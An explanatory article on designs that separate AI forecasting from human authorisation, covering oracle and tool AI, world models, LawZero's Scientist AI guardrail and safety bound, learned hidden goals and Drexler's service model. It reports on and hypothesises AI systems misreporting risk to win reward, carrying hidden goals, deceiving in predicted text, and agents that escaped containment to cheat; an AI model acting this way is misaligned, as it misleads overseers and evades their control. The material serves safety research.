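# Separating prediction from permission in AI planning

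## The design and its parts

Separating prediction from permission is a design for advanced AI in which a trained system forecasts what would happen if someone carried out a proposed plan, and people decide which plans go ahead. The design responds to the worry that a capable AI agent whose aims differ from its owners' may act on those aims before anyone notices. An AI agent here means a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world. If an AI supplies only forecasts, people might be able to use its knowledge and still make the decisions themselves.

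The idea dates from at least 2005 and has taken several forms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most fully worked out, Scientist AI, which is built around a predictor with no stake in what its predictions bring about. The versions use quite different mechanisms, but all of them have to fill the same five roles.

### Five roles

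A plan generator proposes plans or searches for them. A forecaster estimates what would probably follow if a plan were carried out. An outcome evaluator ranks those consequences by whatever standard its owners supply. An authoriser grants or refuses permission, and an executor carries out the permitted plan. People or machines can fill most of these roles, but the design reserves the authoriser's role for people.

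In an invented example, a water utility must replace an old pumping station that serves 40,000 households, and its engineers draw up three plans. Under plan A, contractors build a new station beside the old one and switch over at the end. Under plan B, they replace the pumps one at a time while the station keeps running. Under plan C, they shut the station, supply the district through a temporary bypass main, and rebuild the station completely. The utility's board asks the forecaster about two outcomes. Success means full capacity within two years and within budget. Supply failure means that at least 5,000 households lose water for more than a day during the works.

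| Plan | Probability of success | Probability of supply failure |
|---|---|---|
| A: build alongside | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| B: replace pump by pump | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| C: shut down and bypass | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Each entry is a conditional forecast of the form "if plan B is run, supply failure has probability 0.06". The two figures in a row need not add up to one, because a project can cause an outage and still finish on time.

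To choose a plan from these numbers, the board needs an evaluator, which could be as simple as a formula. Suppose success adds 100 points and a supply failure subtracts *w* points, so that a plan's score is 100 times its probability of success minus *w* times its probability of supply failure. With *w* at 200, B wins with 73 points, against 66 for A and 60 for C. With *w* at 500, A wins with 60, against 55 for B and 15 for C. Plan C scores highest only if *w* is below about 56, B if it is between there and 375, and A if it is higher. Knowledge about pumps can't determine *w*, because it expresses how bad the board thinks it is for 5,000 households to lose their water. A different board could reasonably choose another value, or reject the formula and ask the engineers for a fourth plan. If the board votes for B, the contractors become the executor, and their permission covers plan B as described.

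An ordinary AI agent does all of this inside one trained system. Suppose the utility instead gives such an agent an email account, the power to place orders, and the instruction to replace the station as cheaply as possible. The agent may write out some steps and comment on risk, but what it has learned about outages and how much weight it gives them are stored in the same parameters that determine its next action, which may be a signed order to a contractor. The board sees no table of probabilities and doesn't vote before the order is sent. Engineers can add a confirmation prompt so that the agent has an authoriser, but the authoriser still learns about the plan from the system that chose it.

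### World models and planning by roll-out

To forecast what a plan would do, a system needs a world model, which is a learned or written model that predicts how a situation changes, especially in response to actions. According to the lecture slides *AI World Models*, from San Diego State University, a model is not a world model if its predicted future stays the same when the action changes. A program that extends last year's water demand into next year fails this test because it can't account for someone switching off a pump. Large language models and video generators pass only sometimes, because they may continue a text or a scene plausibly without tracking what a particular intervention would change.

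*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of world models in a survey of the literature on their safety. The model compresses past observations and actions into an internal state, *z*, which stands in for the true, only partly observed state of the world. For each possible action *a*, it then gives a probability distribution over the next state, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). It often also predicts reward, safety cost, or whether the episode ends.

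A roll-out chains such predictions together. For plan B, the starting state might record four working pumps, the reservoir level and the season. The first action takes pump one out of service. The model gives a distribution over possible states a month later, and the computer draws one at random as the starting point for the second month's action. After 24 rounds the computer has one imagined history of the project. It repeats this process 1,000 times, and if 60 of the histories include an outage that meets the board's definition, the forecast for supply failure is 0.06. A second batch of 1,000 would typically give a forecast within about 0.01 of that, so sampling error matters far less here than the accuracy of the model, whose errors cannot be corrected by running it more times.

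Errors also build up along the chain, since each step takes the previous step's output as its input. If the model had a 99 per cent chance of getting each month right, independently of the others, it would get all 24 right about 79 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a month, it would do so only 29 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some cancel out, so these figures show only roughly how quickly a long roll-out can drift. The usual remedy in robotics is to plan several steps ahead, execute one, look at the result and plan again. This works well for a robot arm but is harder to use when a plan needs permission, because a plan revised after month three is no longer the one the board approved. The board must either vote again or have delegated some of its authority in advance.

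How a world model is used in a decision matters as much as how good it is. Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses. In planning with a model, a search procedure queries the model to compare sequences of actions while the system is running. In learning from imagination, developers use roll-outs to train a policy, the part of a system that picks actions, and the finished policy may never use the model again. In model-mediated evaluation, the model tests or ranks candidates and issues no actions itself. The design needs this third use, whether or not it includes the others. A policy trained on roll-outs may act very competently, but its predictions went into its training, and an authoriser may have no forecast to inspect when the policy acts.

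Some world models would also serve a board poorly because they leave out information it needs. MuZero, a game-playing system that plans by tree search, learns to predict only what its search uses, such as reward and value, and does not reconstruct what it observes. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. A model trained only to predict the cost and completion date of construction work might treat a full reservoir and a half-empty one as the same state. The second column of the board's table would then be worthless, even if the model's cost forecasts were excellent.

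Another family of models uses shared parameters to predict futures and choose actions. According to the survey, this may help with learning and with coherence over long horizons. It also blurs the line between forecasting and acting, and an error in the shared part can corrupt both. Wang and colleagues therefore classify these systems by which functions depend on which, rather than by the modules shown in a diagram. Similarly, drawing the five roles as separate boxes does not make them independent.

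### Training to predict and training for results

Developers can produce a trained system in two quite different ways, and much of the case for the design depends on the difference.

Training to predict starts from a fixed set of records. Suppose the utility's forecaster learns from 400 past pump replacements. Given the circumstances and the plan for each one, the model assigns a probability to a supply outage and receives a penalty based on what happened, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If an outage occurred and the model had given it a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3; at 0.6, it would have been 0.5. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total penalty over all 400 cases. Because the recorded outages happened years ago, the model's answers can't affect how often they occurred, and it can lower its penalty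 only by predicting better.

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a reward based on what happens as a result, and becomes more likely to produce outputs of the rewarded kind. The data depend on the system's own behaviour, so an output can earn a higher reward by changing what happens next. If the utility trained its forecaster this way, it might reward the system whenever the board adopted a plan that came in under budget. Plan C is the cheapest to build, but the board will probably reject it if the forecaster reports a 0.15 probability of supply failure. A version of the system that reported 0.04 would collect more reward, so training would favour the lower number, even though nobody had asked for a misleading one and the system need not have anything like an intention to mislead.

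Bengio and colleagues use the term implicit agency for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified, and they attribute it largely to training that favours a model for the effects of its outputs. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer and so pushes it to influence the raters. They propose consequence-invariant training instead, which does not favour any version of a model because of what its deployed outputs cause.

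The contrast is less clear in practice. Bengio and colleagues themselves think that a model trained to predict human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the text it imitates. Learning from imagination also combines the two methods, with a predictive model generating the experience and a reward shaping the policy. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing that a system contains a part trained to predict. The buyer needs to know whether reward for results has shaped the part that produces the forecasts.

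### Oracles and tools

The early literature called this sort of system an oracle. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed the idea in a December 2005 mailing-list reply about "passive AI". Bostrom (2005) compared two goals that people might try to give a superintelligent machine. One was to remake the world in line with what humanity would want on reflection. The other was to find the most accurate answer to a question within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. The second seemed to him easier to specify. He also thought that, before anyone launched something more ambitious, it would be good to ask such a machine what would happen if people did various things, though he had no settled opinion on whether this was the best route.

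His correspondent, Michael Wilson, had already raised a lasting objection to the idea. Wilson argued that an oracle asked for a plan can reshape the world by using the asker as its intermediary. Bostrom's reply dealt mostly with who should be allowed to ask. He wanted to restrict that right, and he argued that an unwise person with an oracle was probably no worse than the same person building a world-changing AI directly. This does not answer Wilson's objection, which also applies to wise askers if they cannot see what is wrong with the plan.

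In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found considerable difficulties even in this narrow design and reviewed methods of controlling it.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to how this literature framed the problem. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to that institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Among other complaints, he said its staff neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent. As he read them, discussions of oracles assumed a machine that either had its own goals and was locked in a box, or had somehow been designed to want to be helpful. His more ordinary example was Google Maps, which scores many routes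 on such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can change the settings, take another road or stay at home. Nothing in the software favours misleading the driver, because it isn't maximising anything that depends on the driver's choice.

Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action. A tool instead reports the action to its user, along with its likely intermediate results and other actions that would also score well. Programmers can choose which second step to write whenever it can be separated from the calculation, and he believed that nearly all modern software allowed this. A tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate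 deception from it.

He also answered objections he had heard in conversation. Some people worried that a tool must act in order to gather data. He replied that it can take its data as given and openly recommend what further data people should collect. Others said that competitors would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He thought this called for security measures against reckless builders but didn't show that agents were the only possibility. He was more tentative on the central point. He had an intuition, but not great confidence, that intelligence consists of separable steps, considering actions and scoring them, before any action takes place. This is the weakest part of the argument today. Programmers in 2012 could usually point to the line of code where scoring ended and execution began. A large neural network has no such line, and the hybrid models that Wang and colleagues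 describe are designed without one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled that he had once guessed AI experts were unworried because they had strong reasons, such as the tool–agent distinction. He reported that he no longer believed this. The change concerned the experts' reasons, not whether tools are safer than agents.

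### Where the plans come from

The map comparison makes it easy to overlook one of the five roles, producing candidate actions. Karnofsky's first instruction, to calculate which action is best, requires the program to produce candidates, forecast the results of each and score them. Producing candidates is fairly easy for a map service, because the road network already contains every possible route and the software only has to search it. No comparable network exists for replacing a pumping station, let alone for curing a disease or running an economy. Someone has to think of the plans, which may take most of the skill.

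In the example, engineers drew up the options, which is why the case looks so safe. A utility that wanted better options could use a machine to generate thousands of variants, submit each to the forecaster and pass the best few to the board. The plans might well improve, but the forecasts would become harder to trust because, as Wang and colleagues note, optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose that every variant really carries a 0.15 chance of supply failure, and that the forecaster's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest estimate will average about 0.12 among three variants and about 0.05 among 1,000. The forecaster still reports what it estimates and is just as accurate on a typical plan, but the larger search tends to select a plan whose risk the forecaster underestimates by more.

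A machine plan generator also determines which plans the authoriser sees and can choose from. If developers trained the generator on results, such as how often the authoriser approves its plans, the pressures they kept away from the forecaster would still shape the plans. Bengio and colleagues place any agency their system needs in explicit, auditable code around the predictor. They also state that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

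### What the design takes for granted

The board's vote gives the protection it appears to give only if the forecaster has no stake in which plan is chosen. Suppose the true risk of a supply failure under plan C is 0.15, but the forecaster reports 0.04. With *w* at 200, C's score rises from 60 to 82 and overtakes B's. The error would take a long time to detect from outcomes, because only one plan runs, so nobody learns what the others would have done, and plan C would avoid a supply failure 85 times in 100 even at the true risk.

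The forecasts must also be accurate for plans that nobody has tried, and even a disinterested forecaster can fail at this. Suppose that in the past, utilities used bypass mains only where they had a large reservoir. The records would then show few outages under bypass, and a model trained on them might wrongly attribute the low outage rate to the bypass when the reservoir was the cause. The board needs to know what would happen if it chose plan C in its own district, which may have a small reservoir, and records from places where others chose that plan are an imperfect guide.

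The design also needs board members who can judge what they see, including what is missing from it. The table covers two outcomes because the board asked about two. A bypass main could contaminate the water without interrupting the supply, and no column covers that risk, though the forecaster might have good information about it. The table's three rows are easy to read, but it is much harder to check that a long engineering document, possibly machine-written, matches the row that summarises it.

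Finally, nothing may run without permission. The contractors must carry out plan B, not a cheaper variation. The forecaster also needs permission for anything it does to gather information, such as contacting suppliers or testing a valve. Publishing the forecast arguably needs permission too. If the utility publishes a figure of 0.15 for plan C, households may start storing water and bidders may raise their prices. Bengio and colleagues therefore count releasing an answer as an action. Their system puts each answer through a guardrail, an automatic check that blocks an action or answer when its predicted harm is too high. If the guardrail blocks the answer, the system returns no prediction.

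## The view that a forecaster can be trained without goals

The utility's board needs a forecaster with no stake in which plan the board picks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, believes that developers can train one, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to work out how. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio asked whether it was still wise to model machines on human intelligence, which includes the capacity for agency and deception, as they approach human competence. His later post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes AI agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

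LawZero proposes Scientist AI and calls its forecaster the Predictor. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the Predictor to a network of theories that people can query. The Predictor is only partly like a human scientist, because real scientists have loyalties and some are skilled manipulators. Bengio and colleagues make the mathematical case. They trace the data from raw text to a released answer, then bound the chance that training produces something dangerous.

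### Rewriting the sources

Before training, software rewrites the data so that every record is true, a step Bengio and colleagues call epistemic contextualisation. Each record is then either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and the date. Most human writing becomes communication acts. For example, a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is true, even though the FAQ's claim is false.

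Suppose a pump maker claims in a 2024 brochure that its K-series pumps last 20 years. An ordinary language model learns to continue sentences about K-series pumps the way brochures do. The Predictor learns that the brochure contains this claim. It treats whether the pumps last 20 years as a latent variable, an unobserved fact whose probability it must estimate from everything it observes.

The target for that probability is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given a starting probability, called the prior, and all the records. With invented numbers, suppose the claim has a prior of 0.5. Because the maker sells pumps, it would print the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these likelihoods and rescales, so the brochure raises the probability only to 0.61. An inspector then measures heavy wear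 in a K-series pump after 12 years. If such a reading has probability 0.1 when the claim is true and 0.5 when it is false, the posterior is 0.24. In Scientist AI, the prior covers whole causal models of the world, probably favoring those with short descriptions. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly, so developers train a network to approximate it.

Someone still has to decide which statements count as facts. The paper by Bengio and colleagues classes "The Earth orbits the Sun" as factual and treats published scientific theories as communication acts, while LawZero's plainer account lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as factual. Both classifications are defensible, but classing a false statement as fact would do more damage than an ordinary error in the data, because the Predictor would treat the statement as observed. Bengio and colleagues suggest quality checks and a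 conservative default, and they specify what the rewriting must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm for it.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor takes a statement and some context, and returns a probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, it gives rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 a probability of 0.05. The training loss reaches zero only if every answer equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the model and the data, and not on any effects the answers might have. An honest answer can therefore be wrong when there is little data.

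For harder questions, a second trained component called the Explainer proposes hidden causes that might affect the answer, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. Suppose the board asks about a supply failure under plan C, and the Explainer proposes "the reservoir is less than half full". The Predictor might give that statement a probability of 0.25, and put the chance of failure at 0.45 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. The overall chance of failure is then 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15. A real system would sample several sets of causes and average over them. The board would see the reservoir level listed as a reason for the estimate and could send someone to check it.

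The Explainer has one fixed requirement. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed something, it must include the truth of the claim among the candidate causes. This trains the Predictor to judge truth in fields such as politics or management, where there are many opinions and few measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be better explanations than hearsay because one fact can account for many records. For example, if K-series pumps wear out early, that explains the inspector's reading, a run of complaints and a rival's advertisement, whereas "people say so" needs a separate explanation for each.

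Bengio and colleagues assume that a statement written as a fact will come to represent a claim about the world inside the network, and much of their argument depends on this. "K-series pumps last 20 years" could instead come to mean "a well-informed engineer would write this", and the two readings agree on most of the data. Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong reading would fit worse across paraphrases, translations and measurements. They propose testing the assumption with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

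Their result on overconfidence also assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the queries people put to it. They count it as a failure when, for example, the Predictor gives a harm a probability below 0.05 although the posterior is above 0.10. They prove that, under this assumption, such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but they don't show that a real network will converge.

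### Training with no reward for steering

An accurate forecaster could still be dangerous if it could make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then throws the match. Consequence-invariant training is meant to ensure that no version of the Predictor gains from making its forecasts come true.

Under the rule, the loss, the parameter updates, and the choice among saved versions may depend only on how well answers fit the fixed dataset. If the utility's district loses water next year, developers can include the outage in the data for a later training run, but they can't use it to decide which current version to keep. Choosing the version with the best record in the field would favour a version that had made the world easier to predict.

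The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the effects of releasing its own answers. For example, it can estimate how households would react if the utility published a figure for plan C. Training penalises it for misjudging that reaction but never rewards it for causing a particular one. When an answer would change the outcome it describes, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses what to release, using criteria that people can audit.

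Bengio and colleagues also define neutrality mathematically. They consider relabellings of the future that leave the past and the prior unchanged, and require training to treat a network and its relabelled counterpart identically. In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at each tick. The released forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, anywhere between a quarter and three quarters, so any forecast in that range comes true. A predictor could therefore move the counter to +10 and hold it there while remaining accurate. The symmetry requirement prevents this because swapping left and right turns a pull towards +10 into a pull towards −10, and a predictor that stays the same under the swap can't favour one over the other.

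Even in this small example, the symmetry does not prevent a predictor from holding the counter at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection from symmetry depends on how many such symmetries a problem has, but they do not analyse this. The board's plans differ in cost and risk, and no simple symmetry exchanges a future with plan B for one with plan C. For decisions like that, the rule against rewarding consequences probably matters more than the symmetry.

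The rule also covers only one training run at a time. If customers complain that a Predictor blocks too many answers, and LawZero changes the settings before training the next one, then results from deployment have influenced which kind of Predictor developers keep, even though neither run broke the rule. This feedback loop is much slower and weaker than reinforcement learning, but it would continue for as long as developers adjust training in response to customers.

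### The guardrail

The guardrail gets its harm estimates from the Predictor itself. The designers first describe a harmful event in words. For each proposed answer, the Predictor estimates how likely that event is if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer, and the guardrail compares the two probabilities. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 per cent and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30 per cent, so the system withholds the figure.

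The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If the designers set the threshold at 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01, because that adds 2.3 to the log-odds. It allows an answer that raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.32, which adds only 0.09 to the log-odds, although the increase in plain probability is more than twice as large. The rule therefore blocks smaller increases in probability when a harm is rare than when it is already common.

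A threshold for single answers also doesn't limit the combined effect of many answers. If 200 answers each added 0.02 to the log-odds, each would pass, but together they would raise a risk of 0.001 to about 0.05 if their effects simply added up. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They acknowledge that even a perfect Predictor would meet this limit only under a further condition, which someone must check or assume for each use.

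People choose the harmful event and both limits in advance, and software applies them to each answer. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, and they believe a weaker definition is enough for their argument. The guardrail also depends on silence being safe. That assumption is reasonable when someone asks about toxins, but less so when an operator asks which valve to close during a flood.

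### The safety bound

Because one network produces both the answers and the harm estimates, a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm would disable its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harmful event, over the whole deployment, by more than the designers' limit. The comparison is with a system that always stays silent. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training ends with such a Predictor:

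probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of both factors sort all possible Predictors into bands by loss, so that each band contains networks that fit the target about equally well. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. The invented numbers below show how the two factors combine when C_bad is 1,000.

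| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share after training, at most | Chance that training ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Middle | 4 in a billion | 4 in a million | 0.1 |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 2 in a million | 0.9 |

R_shell is the largest entry in the first column of shares, 4 in a billion, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives a bound of 4 in a million. Weighting each band by the chance that training ends there gives a tighter figure, 2.2 in a million. The theorem uses the worst band because nobody knows in advance where training will stop. If C_bad were a billion instead of 1,000, the bound would be 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

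The proof is short, but showing that the two factors are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't measure them, and write that neither can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody could find the dangerous share of the low-loss band by sampling them and counting. Researchers could search narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

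The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

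An appendix makes the same point with geometry. It represents the errors of each Predictor in a band as an arrow of fixed length, in a space with one dimension for every possible query. Harm depends on only a few of those dimensions. Suppose there are a million dimensions, harm depends on 100 of them, and a Predictor can be dangerous only if at least 1 per cent of its squared error lies in those 100. For an arrow pointing in a random direction, the average share is 0.01 per cent, and the chance that it reaches 1 per cent is below 10 to the power of −7,800.

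Trained networks, however, don't make errors in random directions. Every answer comes from the same parameters, so one learned error can affect thousands of answers. If a Predictor had learned that slow emotional pressure is harmless, it could misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one Predictor in 100 made this error, the dangerous share would be about 0.01, far above 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that many networks in the band share. Whether they do seems to be the main empirical question about R_shell.

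They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal favouring dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour some by accident if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the size of parameter updates. They propose checking whether such quantities can distinguish harmful Predictors from others with equal loss. A simpler result avoids the argument about C_bad by considering the limit of unlimited computation, where the Predictor matches the posterior. Safety then requires only that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the posterior. But a developer has to stop training at some point, and this result guarantees nothing about the Predictor at that point.

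### What the argument excludes

The theorem concerns harm as the posterior would predict it from the data the developers collected. If nobody recorded that bypass mains can contaminate water, a Predictor that fails to predict contamination may match its target perfectly and count as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes of this kind, priors or datasets that someone has engineered to steer the result, and deployments in which several Predictors interact.

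They also exclude deliberate misuse, which Bengio takes very seriously. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he now thought it probably more likely that a small group would use AI to concentrate power than that people would lose control of it. Part of his reason was that he could see a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control. Someone who wanted to cause harm could remove the guardrail.

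The guarantee also does not cover hostile queries, although the design may give some protection against them. The Predictor would treat an order to ignore its previous instructions as a fact about what somebody wrote, and it is not trained to follow orders. Agents that other people build around the Predictor need their own safety case.

The case is theoretical so far, as Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents it as a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. One would further train an existing language model on rewritten data and compare its honesty and reasoning with those of conventional models. This could provide useful evidence, but the formal argument would not apply to the resulting model, because the argument requires a Predictor that does not start from a pretrained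 language model.

### A goal inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, 2019) describes how training for one objective can produce a network that searches internally for outputs that serve a different goal. The network may do well in training because good performance serves that goal, and then behave differently later. This risk applies to a Predictor because it needs a process for working out good plans in order to forecast what hackers or rival firms will do, and that process might come to select the Predictor's own answers.

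Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't affect the bound. A hidden goal can cause serious harm only through a pattern of underestimated risks, and Predictors with such a pattern already count towards R_shell. The training queries must also include a minimum share of questions about harm, so these errors increase the loss. A false reassurance reached through the Explainer would need a chain of stated reasons, and training penalises chains whose probabilities are inconsistent. The Predictor also has no memory between queries, so it can't store a plan from one query to the next.

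But the penalty could be too small to matter. Suppose 5 per cent of training queries concern harm and a Predictor gets one in a million of those badly wrong, with a penalty of 3 each time. Its average loss rises by 0.00000015. That increase would be hardly detectable in training, but a disaster might depend on that one query in a million. The Predictor's lack of memory also offers less protection than it appears to, because the system may include earlier queries in the context it gives the Predictor.

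A hidden goal undermines the remaining argument, the one from rarity, much as a shared blind spot does. A single goal could produce ten thousand errors that would be a remarkable coincidence if they arose separately. The theorem still holds if networks with such goals exist, since R_shell counts them. But its value then depends on how common goal-directed networks are among those that predict well, and nobody can settle that by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that a process in the network's weights might give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They also say they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

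*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique posted on LessWrong before the 2026 paper, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent and that the training method would fall short in both theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The later design partly addresses that objection, because the Predictor now forecasts the effects of its own released answers.

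### Predicting a dangerous AI

A predictor without goals might still do harm by accurately predicting something that has them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines this danger in a language model used purely as a predictor, where the user describes a situation and asks what text would appear in it. A user who wants help with a hard research problem might ask for a paper that solves it. The model must predict who would write such a paper, and the most likely author may be an advanced AI. If the model predicts that this AI would be deceptive, an accurate prediction of its paper could contain the deception.

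An ambitious request makes this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems write a fifth of all research papers. If the user asks for a routine result that people and AI systems are equally likely to produce, the chance that an AI wrote the paper is also a fifth. If the user asks for a result that has a 0.1 chance of appearing in an AI's paper and a 0.001 chance of appearing in a human's, the chance of an AI author rises to 96 per cent. Hubinger and colleagues suggested making requests that a human could plausibly fulfil and specifying circumstances that make a powerful AI less likely, such as an earlier date. That limits how far the method can go beyond what people can already do.

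Scientist AI avoids the most direct version of the problem because its users ask whether a statement is true. If a deceptive AI wrote a paper, the data would record that the AI wrote it, and the Predictor would judge the paper's claims against the other evidence. However, Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor could still predict text word by word, since that helps show that the design loses no capability. Anyone who used it that way to write plans would bring the problem back. Something also has to produce the plans, and the LawZero overview *The Scientist AI* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. The generator could propose a plan that a dangerous AI would have written, and safety would then depend on the estimator detecting it.

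In a subtler version, the Predictor explains its data with the hypothesis that a malicious agent is behind them. Bengio and colleagues address this possibility, though they don't discuss the 2023 paper. They argue that the posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one, just as a detective can describe a murderer. If that explanation came to dominate, people could discover it by asking the Predictor. It should also make the guardrail more cautious, because a Predictor that assigns high probability to such an agent will predict that it does harm.

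That is a good answer as long as the Predictor reports its belief and the designers' definition of harm covers what the agent would do. It helps less if the agent has already influenced the data. AI systems now write some of the text that developers collect, and a system with an agenda could publish many plausible claims under different names. Labelling each claim with its source would help the Predictor discount them only if it could detect that the sources were connected. The argument depends on nobody having curated the data adversarially, which developers can't guarantee for the open web.

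### From guardrail to agent

LawZero's immediate aim is to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told *The Guardian* the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, LawZero can't rely on a small Predictor for long, and matching the most capable agents will be expensive.

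For that reason, critics fear that the work will arrive too late. Wiblin says that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, and that a Predictor at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments committed another C$300 million in September. Bengio told Wiblin that the method can reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models, and that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try, even without a guarantee of success.

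He also plans to use the Predictor as more than a guardrail. He explained that once developers have an honest Predictor, they can use it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions based on those estimates. He believes that a modified form of the same mathematics can give an agent built this way similar guarantees. LawZero describes such agents as a current research direction.

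## The view that planning should be divided among separate systems

In Scientist AI, one trained network makes the forecasts and also estimates how much harm releasing them would cause, so the whole design depends on that network. Other researchers want to divide the work so that a bad plan can run only if several separate systems fail together. In one version, AI systems propose and criticise plans while people choose among them. In another, a plan may run only if a computer can check a proof that it meets a written standard.

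### Services in place of one agent

The first version comes from Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he wrote that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a rational agent with something like a mind, and that the idea of a rational agent began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He looked instead at how people produce AI and what they use it for. Developers choose a task and build a system that performs it. Research and development is a collection of such tasks, so AI could gradually automate the development of more AI. The result, which Drexler called comprehensive AI services, would be an expanding range of services that together do what people expected from a single general intelligence. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his description of agents as "a class of service-providing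 products", which people could order or do without.

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the subject, which Sotala (2020) edited, defines a service as an AI system that performs a task within set limits on its results, resources and time. The definition doesn't limit what the system knows, so a superhuman translator would qualify even though it would need detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science.

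In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler applied this thinking to large projects. He argued that language models are suited to generating plans because they produce many different outputs on request and their users discard most of them. In an open agency, people state a goal as a prompt, and several generative models propose plans. Independent critics help select one, and task-specific agents carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Other systems monitor the results and guide revisions. Drexler thought a single agent was fine for driving a car or playing a board game, but for building a factory or developing a drug, he saw serious drawbacks and no real gain in merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque process.

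Drexler also said that the components need not be weak, and that any role could go to an arbitrarily capable model. The protection comes from requiring the system that writes a plan to output it in a form another system can use. People can often read the plan too, and he suggested rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

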